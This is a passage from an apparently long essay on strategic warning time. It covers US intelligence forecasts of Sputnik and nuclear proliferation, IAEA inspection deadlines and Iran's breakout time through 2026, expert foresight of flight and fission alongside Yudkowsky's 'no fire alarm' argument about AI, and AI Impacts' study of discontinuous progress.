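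US officials had expected the Soviets to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, even though it is famous as a surprise. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), a history published in the CIA's own journal, shows that US intelligence judged in a national estimate of December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in another of March 1957 that they could do it that year. The Soviets launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. The CIA had warned President Dwight Eisenhower and a few senior members of Congress, but not the public, and the alarm that followed the launch fed fears of a "missile gap".

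The CIA's success was more limited than it looked. In a 1958 review, the agency admitted that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite", only that they could. In July 1957 its director, Allen Dulles, had written that the evidence was too thin to give a probability for the date. The agency was also somewhat lucky with the timing. In early 1956 its scientific analysts had thought an all-out Soviet effort could put up a satellite in late 1956 or early 1957, but the Soviets launched none then.

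The harm to the United States was a loss of prestige, which CIA officials had warned of since 1954. In 1955 Eisenhower's administration chose a new rocket, Vanguard, that would not be ready before 1958. It turned down an Army proposal that promised a satellite launch a year earlier. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles and did not think coming second would matter much. By the test of margin this was "warning unused", although he had considered the warning and decided the harm was not worth avoiding.

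### How often the estimates were right

A single forecast stated as a probability is hard to score. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual remedy is to collect many 70% forecasts and see whether about 70% of them come true.

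Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. These did not include estimates of when a country would be able to acquire them. Miller counted an assessment as correct if the analysts gave an event odds above 50% and it happened within the stated period, or gave it lower odds and it did not happen. The standard period was ten years. Close to 80% of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960, according to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, and averaged about 87% from 1960 to 1966.

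Miller left out another 54 assessments because words such as "might" or "possibly" made them impossible to score. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring accuracy, but assessments this vague are of little use to a minister. Counting them as failures would lower the overall success rate from 78% to 62%.

The improvement also looks different when false alarms and misses are counted separately. The percentages in the appendix work out to these numbers of assessments:

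| Assessment and result | 1957-58 | 1960-66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged likely, and it happened | 14 | 43 |
| Judged unlikely, but it happened | 4 | 13 |
| Judged likely, but it did not happen | 18 | 8 |
| Judged unlikely, and it did not happen | 7 | 92 |

False alarms fell from 18 of 43 assessments in the first period to 8 of 156 in the second, but the analysts missed about the same share of the events that happened, 4 of 18 (22%) and then 13 of 56 (23%). Average accuracy rose sharply as they became much better at recognising countries that did not want the bomb. The numbers for the 1950s are small and the same countries recur, so the true miss rates could differ somewhat, but there is no sign here that the warnings became more reliable.

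Analysts can get a high average score when most cases are easy. If five countries out of 100 are secretly building a bomb, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time and miss all five. American analysts did much better than that, but easy cases did raise their score. They were right every time about Norway, Spain and Denmark, but in only one of three assessments of South Africa, which later built nuclear weapons. Miller also scored a similar American estimate from 1974, the year India's nuclear test surprised Washington, and found that 89% of its judgments were correct.

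Bollfrass, whose India study was discussed earlier, reports even higher figures for American and British intelligence in a wider comparison that includes West and East Germany. He writes in a summary for the politics website Good Authority that well over 90% of American and British estimates were correct, while the continental European services were wrong about half the time.

These figures are not directly comparable with Miller's. In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass compares each full assessment with what historians now know about the programme, and he judges statements about capability as well as intent. Capability was easier to assess, since the agencies usually described a country's existing facilities correctly but struggled to predict what it would do with them. He also calls one American assessment of India "vague but accurate", whereas Miller would have excluded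 it if it was too vague to test. This kind of scoring can favour cautious agencies. Bollfrass writes that West German intelligence offered so little analysis of India's programme that it had "little opportunity to be wrong".

An assessment can be correct even when analysts have missed the most important fact. From 1978 Argentina secretly built a plant for enriching uranium, a process that can produce material for bombs. British analysts, who did not know about the plant, found no evidence of a weapons programme in their 1979 and 1980 assessments. Bollfrass considers these assessments accurate because Argentina probably never meant to build a bomb. If it had, the same assessments would have been a serious failure. Written American intelligence assessments also did not mention the plant before Argentina announced it in 1983, though the CIA claimed in 1985 to have known about it since 1981.

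Bollfrass finds that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates, with Iraq in 2003 a major exception. Underestimates are also more dangerous for anyone relying on warning time, because they make the lead time look longer than it is. In a recent example, intelligence agencies had warned for decades that North Korea would be able to strike the American mainland by about 2018, which proved roughly right. Yet President Donald Trump was reportedly told that he had at least four years to slow or stop such a missile. The older, looser forecast was more accurate, as it was for the Soviet bomb.

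### Why the forecasts improved

Miller concludes that analysts learned from their early failures, and the online appendix tests several other explanations. American spy satellites began operating just before accuracy rose, but they concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved mainly for Japan and America's European allies. President John F. Kennedy gave the subject more attention, but he took office in 1961, after the improvement. New leadership did not cause the improvement either. Eight of the 13 people who sat on the board supervising the estimates in 1957 were still there in both 1958 and 1960, while accuracy rose from 56% to 92%.

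It helped that analysts reassessed the same countries every year or two. The June 1957 estimate was the first of many on would-be nuclear states (National Security Archive, 2005). American intelligence also completed nearly 150 reviews of its own past estimates in about seven years from 1955.

But hardly any of the ten-year forecasts made in 1957 and 1958 could have run their course by 1960, so the analysts cannot have learned much from final results. They probably noticed instead that the programmes they had expected were not appearing. Such feedback helps analysts reduce false alarms but does little to reduce misses, because they cannot learn from a hidden programme until somebody finds it. This may be why false alarms fell in the 1960s and the miss rate did not.

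The CIA also repeatedly estimated between 1946 and 1949 when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, but it had no result to check its estimates against until the United States could detect a Soviet test. In 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told the air force to develop a system to detect foreign nuclear tests. On 3 September 1949 one of its planes, flying from Japan to Alaska with special air filters, picked up radioactive debris from a Soviet test. Burr notes that this was the system's 112th alert and that natural events had caused the other 111. The Soviet government had kept the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it. Without those filters, the CIA might have kept forecasting a first bomb for 1953.

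Air sampling could detect a test only after it happened, but this still gave American officials warning of the arsenal that would follow. They were proposing a large military build-up by April 1950. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953.

Photographs could show preparations as well as results, as they did at Lop Nor, but not establish what a government intended. Satellite pictures of India's nuclear facilities did little to help analysts judge whether India would build a bomb. Inspectors on the ground can learn more. Bollfrass finds that stricter checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, tended to accompany better intelligence estimates. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared sites make secret weapons work harder to hide, although Iraq hid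 a programme from them before 1991.

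## Nuclear inspections designed to give warning in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to account for the uranium and plutonium in countries that have promised not to make nuclear weapons. They are supposed to check often enough to notice missing material before a country could make a bomb from it. The agency set its inspection schedule by working out how long making the bomb would take, whereas the British Cabinet in 1919 and the CIA in 1948 had tried to predict when a danger would arrive.

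### How the agency set its deadlines

The IAEA's current safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency uses conversion times to set its timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of declared material from peaceful use.

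| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7-10 days | One month |
| The same, in compounds or mixtures | Same | 1-3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1-3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3-12 months | One year |

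Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235. The goals in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The agency was still applying the one-month goal to Iran in 2025, but it may accept longer delays in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared activity.

Detection times are meant to "correspond approximately" to conversion times, but the match is loose. Suppose inspectors check a store of metal every 30 days and the country removes some just after a visit. It could turn the metal into bomb parts within ten days, about three weeks before the next inspection. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest conversion time, so even the slowest conversion may leave no time to spare. The goals also include no response time, so governments would have to act during the steps that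 conversion time leaves out, such as assembling the bomb. The agency relies partly on deterrence, since a country that expects inspectors to catch it within weeks may never start.

The calculation is cautious in other ways. The agency assumes that the country already has the workshops it needs, has practised with dummy parts and has built every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The agency also sets its error rates in advance. When inspectors check the accounts by measuring material, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion at the "high" setting and 20% at the "low" one, and usually accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

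All these figures apply to material that a country has declared. Inspectors can notice that a declared cylinder of uranium is missing, but not that a country is enriching uranium they don't know about.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors did not routinely enter.

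Iraq had also planned to use its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. Inspectors checked that fuel in November 1990 and found it all there. Allied bombing interrupted the programme two months later, and the agency learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The November finding was correct, but it gave governments no warning that Iraq intended to use the fuel before the next visit.

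In 1993 the agency responded by starting a programme to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. Countries that do so must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors visit more places and take samples there to look for traces of nuclear material. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes after 1991 were the most significant in the history of the inspection system and altered its philosophy.

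The protocol is voluntary, and by the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive inspection agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 others it could conclude this only for the declared material.

The International Crisis Group recorded that inspectors used the protocol in 2020 to take samples at a suspected site in Iran. Their wider investigation covered four places where Iran had never declared its nuclear work. In its final assessment, in May 2025, the agency found clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Most of the undeclared work dated from the early 2000s or before, so when sampling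 showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete, it was well over a decade too late to serve as a warning.

### Breakout time and the 2015 agreement

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium, enriched to about 90%, for one bomb if it decided to ignore all limits. In simplified form:

breakout time = enrichment work remaining ÷ work the centrifuges can do per month

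Centrifuges are spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium atoms. Doubling their number halves the breakout time. Better machines also shorten it, because each one enriches uranium faster.

The size of the stockpile and its enrichment level determine how much work remains to produce weapons-grade uranium. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment it is one in 27, at 20% one in five, and at 60% three in five. Enriching uranium to just a few per cent removes most of the unwanted atoms and takes most of the work, so a country with a large stock at 60% has very little enrichment left to do.

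Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers limited each of these quantities. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, to enrich no further than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. These limits were meant to raise Iran's breakout time, which American officials had put at two to three months, to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops.

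The negotiators wanted a year so that governments would have time to confirm a violation and respond to it. The agency's timeliness goals do not include that time. The negotiators also tried to speed up the response. The Security Council resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asked the agency's director to report serious concerns "at any time" instead of waiting for the next regular update. A separate procedure let any one of the major powers bring back UN sanctions within about a month, and no other government could veto it.

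### From a year to less than two weeks

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the agency had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then exceeded them one at a time. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. That was shorter than the agency's one-month goal, so inspectors could have met that goal and still been too late.

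Inspectors were also losing access. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. By September the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, was warning of a decline in "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for material and equipment between visits. The International Crisis Group also recorded his statement.

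Governments saw the one-year margin shrink, because Iran announced most of the steps itself and inspectors measured the growing stockpile. Governments spent much of 2021 and 2022 trying to revive the agreement, but they failed, and Iran's output kept rising. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, found that Iran could make more weapon-grade uranium in November 2024 than it could three months earlier. The first three premises held, but the warning did not lead to an effective response while there was still plenty of time.

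### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). It saw "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the damaged plants.

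The fate of the uranium is less clear. The agency estimated that when the strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the attacks started that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, but it has not explained what they were.

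The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 30 July it reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that a check of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows that inspectors returned that autumn, but only to undamaged sites, none of which held the missing stockpile. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but Iran refused its request for access.

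The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the agency concedes that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has not seen the centrifuge workshops since 2021. The quantities needed to calculate breakout time are therefore all unknown, so any current estimate depends on guesses about what survived.

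Little had changed by November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous three months. They had gone 17 months without a check they are supposed to make monthly.

Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. To prevent this kind of surprise, the agency has a rule that countries must submit plans for a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Under the older rule they could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in 2021.

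Satellites have only partly filled the gap. In September 2026 they showed activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified tunnel complex, but inspectors did not know what was happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* had identified the complex as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme.

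The loss of access is itself a warning sign, and the agency's 2001 glossary lists refusal to admit inspectors among its examples of anomalies. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb almost four years later. But Iran insists that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and Iran had been bombed twice in nine months. A country might refuse access to hide a weapons programme or to avoid revealing targets, so the refusal alone doesn't show which reason applies to Iran.

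### Disputes over breakout time

Critics object that breakout time covers only known plants, while a country that wanted a bomb would more likely enrich uranium in secret. Iran built both of its main enrichment plants in secret, which supports the objection. An exiled opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders revealed Fordow in 2009. Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it was exposed, so outsiders found both in time, but this record would not include a plant that nobody found.

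Defenders of the 2015 agreement answered that a secret plant would also need a secret supply of centrifuges and uranium. Inspectors were watching the centrifuge workshops and the uranium supply, so Iran would have had to hide several operations at once. This argument was good while the monitoring lasted, but it has been much weaker since 2021.

Breakout time also leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the material in less than two weeks but would need several more months to build a weapon. Governments base the estimate on enrichment because inspectors can measure it, whereas a small team can do much of the design work without any nuclear material. Leaving out those months is cautious, but it can make a short breakout time sound like a forecast that a country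 will soon have a bomb. For several years before the 2025 strikes, Iran was within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it built one. When inspectors can no longer check, governments may be tempted to assume the worst, as they did about Iraq in 2003.

Critics also objected that the year would not last. President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, as the limits on centrifuges expired. Supporters thought the delay was still worthwhile and that governments could use it to negotiate new limits. The agreement broke down before either view could be tested.

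### Why the warning held until 2018

Iran never tried to break out while the agreement was in full force, so nobody knows whether a year would have been enough time to respond. But inspectors could show that a breakout would take a year, while British ministers could never support their ten-year assumption in this way. Enrichment suits this kind of warning because it takes time, needs specialised machines and produces material that inspectors can weigh. A timeliness goal, like the capability thresholds that AI developers set for their models, is useful only if someone can measure what it refers to.

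Ordinary inspections had the same advantages, yet they left little or no margin. The 2015 agreement did better because it limited the uranium stockpile and the centrifuges, which made the danger develop more slowly and easier to see. It also settled part of the response in advance, so governments would use less of the year arguing.

The limits and the inspections both depended on Iran's consent, which the other governments had obtained by lifting sanctions. Iran began to withdraw that consent about a year after the United States left the agreement. The strikes of 2025 destroyed most of Iran's known centrifuges, which probably lengthened the time it would need to make a bomb, but they also left inspectors unable to tell how long it would need.

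## How well scientists foresaw their own breakthroughs

When the CIA was estimating the date of the first Soviet bomb, Soviet physicists already had information that would have helped, such as when their reactor had started, and a spy could have stolen it. With a technology that is new to everyone, there may be no such information to steal, because the people building it do not know how close they are. Foresight of discovery is the builders' ability to tell that a breakthrough is near. Their warning time runs from the moment they can tell until somebody uses the technology. Everyone who has to wait for them to share the news gets less warning.

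### What Wright, Rutherford and Fermi said

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright left their camp in North Carolina discouraged because their new glider did not produce enough lift. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised them, told them that nobody had ever done better, but they considered the experiments a failure. Wilbur predicted that human flight was a long way off, and three versions of his prediction survive. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, quoted by Aviation Quotations, he admitted telling Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* includes Wilbur's written account, in which he predicted that flight would come but "not be within our lifetime". Flying magazine dates that account to about a decade after the event. Orville remembered the figure as "a thousand years". The brothers made their first powered flights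 on 17 December 1903.

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times* (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he describes crossing Southampton Row when he realised how Rutherford could be wrong. If an atom split when it absorbed one neutron, and released two, those two could split more atoms, and a large enough mass would keep the reaction going.

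Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He suspected that beryllium, then indium, would work, but neither did. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the experiments that revealed fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons.

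Szilard heard about the discovery of fission in January 1939 and wanted physicists to keep any further results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and could therefore sustain a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, nearly four years after the conversation.

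### Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, used these cases in a 2017 essay to answer people who thought work on AI safety could wait until advanced AI was visibly close.

He argues that a breakthrough can look decades away even to the people who are about to make it, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. He does not think that "fifty years" always means two, since people also said it when flight really was fifty years off. Researchers also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with their current tools, and those tools improve. So a confident statement that something is far away is weak evidence of when it will come.

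He says outsiders are worse at foreseeing breakthroughs because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group knows, and the average researcher knows less. Most people learned that atomic bombs existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

The signs can also be interpreted in more than one way. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky expects every milestone to allow this kind of argument.

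Finally, Yudkowsky argues that evidence alone often fails to make people act. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He concludes that no comparable signal will precede advanced AI, and that people who wait for one will wait too long.

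Yudkowsky's argument allows for many signs of the danger, but he doubts that people will read them correctly, or act if they do. The history mainly supports his opening claim about insiders. His points about ambiguous signs and social pressure could still hold if Wright and Fermi turned out to be poor examples, and Israel's analysts in 1973 showed how easily experts can explain away one sign after another.

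The philosopher Toby Ord drew a more modest conclusion from the same three cases in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks a denial by eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not a reason "to bet our lives against it".

### Doubts about each case

*Failures in technology forecasting?* replies to both writers. It largely agrees with their conclusions but argues that these cases are less clear evidence for them than the writers imply.

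The critic points out that the only evidence for Wilbur Wright's remark is his own later account. He may have invented the remark to make the achievement sound greater, misremembered it, or said it out of frustration. It was also private, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts publish.

The remark seems unlikely to have been invented, since Orville remembered a similar one, and "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" mean about the same to a man of 34. The other evidence fits well with Wilbur having said it out of frustration. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Thrill of Invention*, he wrote that same year that two of the three main difficulties, the wings and the engine, were "to a certain extent solved", which left balance and steering. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers had been close to giving up when Chanute invited Wilbur to speak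 to engineers in Chicago. He gave the speech, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, on 18 September 1901, less than a month after leaving the camp. The remark is therefore weak evidence that he forecast badly, but it does show that an insider's forecast can change within weeks.

The newspapers were more clearly wrong. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the article. The writer was joking at the inventors' expense and had no special knowledge, so the example supports the claim that outsiders are surprised most. The same page gives Wilbur's prediction as a thousand years, the least reliable of the three versions.

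The critic argues that Rutherford's remark partly caused its own failure by provoking Szilard, which makes the quick failure less surprising. A commenter replied that this makes technology look even less predictable, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, and the critic partly conceded the point. But both sides overstate what happened that September. Ord writes that Szilard had his idea "the very next morning", though Szilard himself gave no date, and his idea depended on a condition that no element was then known to meet. Rutherford's forecast did not fail until fission was discovered more than five years later.

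Rutherford may also have meant something narrower. Backreaction notes that he was discussing beams of protons, which consumed far more energy than they released, and he was right about those. But Szilard's editors quote a much broader version of his words from a 1939 biography, in which Rutherford says that "we are not likely ever to be able to" control atomic energy for commercial use.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down the prospect. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace. But he was already doubtful in 1923, when a newspaper interviewed him for *The Power of the Atom*, nine years before the neutron was discovered. Honest doubt therefore explains his public statements at least as well. Ord says that either way, the public could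 not rely on the leading expert. A critic could limit that lesson to subjects where experts have a motive to hide what they think, but experts on dangerous technologies often have such a motive.

Rutherford's remark is the best of the three as an example of a failed public forecast, but the wider failure was that nobody predicted fission. The physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote forty years later that theorists in 1938 could have worked out from what they knew that very heavy nuclei must be unstable, if they had "shown a little more inventiveness". Hindsight may make the reasoning look easier than it was. Szilard had more reason than anyone to look for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and he gave up just before fission was announced.

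The critic's strongest objection is that Fermi's 10% may have been a good estimate even though the chain reaction worked. On this view, Fermi communicated the estimate badly, because most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than 10%. Commenters replied that he still misled his listeners, and that an expert who gave a 10% chance to something true was missing most of the information he needed.

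Szilard gives Fermi more credit than the usual story does. Fermi had independently thought of a chain reaction, discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and was setting up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. By that summer, he and Szilard had been too optimistic for a time. They had believed that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a reaction, but a colleague, George Placzek, found the flaw. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares leave out Fermi's independent work and write that he lost the argument over publishing, but Szilard recalls that in 1939 the head of the physics department decided to publish everything, as Fermi wanted.

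Fermi and Szilard disagreed about how to act on a small chance, and a better forecast would not have settled that disagreement. Szilard wrote that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while he thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Scientists foresaw the atomic bomb poorly before fission was discovered and fairly well afterwards. Within weeks of the news, several physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. By July 1939 Szilard and Eugene Wigner were looking for a way to warn Belgium against selling uranium to Germany. They had about six and a half years between learning of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, but If Anyone Builds It notes that Szilard could not have told the government in 1939 that the first bomb would take six years.

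Almost everyone else had no warning, and scientists' foresight is of little use to people who are not told about it. The critic observes that wartime secrecy makes the bomb an unusual case, and that more people knew than Yudkowsky's account suggests, since Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had programmes too. But even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn of the American bomb project until he became president in April 1945.

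### How little a few quotations can show

Even if all these cases were clear failures, they would not show how often experts are wrong. The critic suspects that the writers looked for mistakes, or remembered the ones that suited their point. Someone searching the whole history of technology could find four bad forecasts whether experts were wrong 99% of the time or only 1%, so finding four is hardly evidence for either figure. Four forecasts chosen at random would be much more informative.

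There may also be fewer good examples than it seems. Ord mentions a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away. The critic checked two quotations from a similar online list and found support for only one.

One commenter defended using hand-picked cases when they come from a small set. If history contains about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies have surprised almost everyone. The reasoning is sound, but it gives only a minimum, which falls to 1% for anyone who rejects the evidence about flight. A rate of 2% would justify some precautions against a very dangerous technology, but it is far too low to show that experts usually fail to foresee their breakthroughs.

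### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

Past progress can also give warning. If a technology improves steadily, people can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a dangerous level, without relying on experts' sense of how close it is. This fails when progress jumps. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such jumps to judge whether AI might make one. It reported the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which it began in 2015 and updated in 2020.

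The group measured each jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

jump = (new level − previous level) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has since raised it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that had been growing by a steady percentage, the researchers extended the percentage growth instead.

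They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out from it.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with any jump of ten years or more | 20 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| All jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Large, robust jumps | 14 |
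| Events that caused the large, robust jumps | 10 |

The ten events include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Several famous inventions are missing, including penicillin. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

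The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. They also asked the public for more, offering between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover magazine. Because they selected for jumps, they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends. The limit is loose partly because they studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

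On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years, so a government watching 100 such trends would see one about every ten years. These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend.

The size of a jump depends heavily on how the researchers extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a trend in which ships grow by a constant amount or percentage each year. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that follows this acceleration cuts the jump to 11 or 13 years.

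A large jump can also come with plenty of warning. The second transatlantic cable, in 1866, put message speeds more than 1,300 years ahead of the trend, but its backers had spent years publicly raising money and trying to lay cables. The study did not examine whether people at the time were surprised, so it is evidence about how well trends predict and only indirectly about how well experts do.

Some jumps were predictable from a different trend, though it is hard to know beforehand which trend to follow. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. They then beat the fastest liners by a factor of four. Grace makes a similar point about missiles. A rocket has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so anyone following rocket progress could have predicted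 a leap in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic.

### Nuclear weapons: a jump in power and a jump in consequences

In the thousand or so years before 1945, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT per kilogram to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

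In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived, though the evidence is weak. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people work hard to find every small improvement. It recommends looking for such measures to avoid surprises.

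Tracking the cost per ton of explosive would have given little warning in 1945. That cost may hardly have changed, but one aircraft could now destroy a city, which had previously taken hundreds. Air defence changed abruptly, because defenders who had planned to shoot down some of the bombers now had to stop every one. Steady progress can also have sudden effects, as when gradual improvements in range made aircraft useful for transatlantic flight. To get warning from a trend, planners have to choose a measure that tracks the harm they fear and work out beforehand at what level their existing defences would stop working.

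## Pandemics: whether an outbreak is seen in time to contain it

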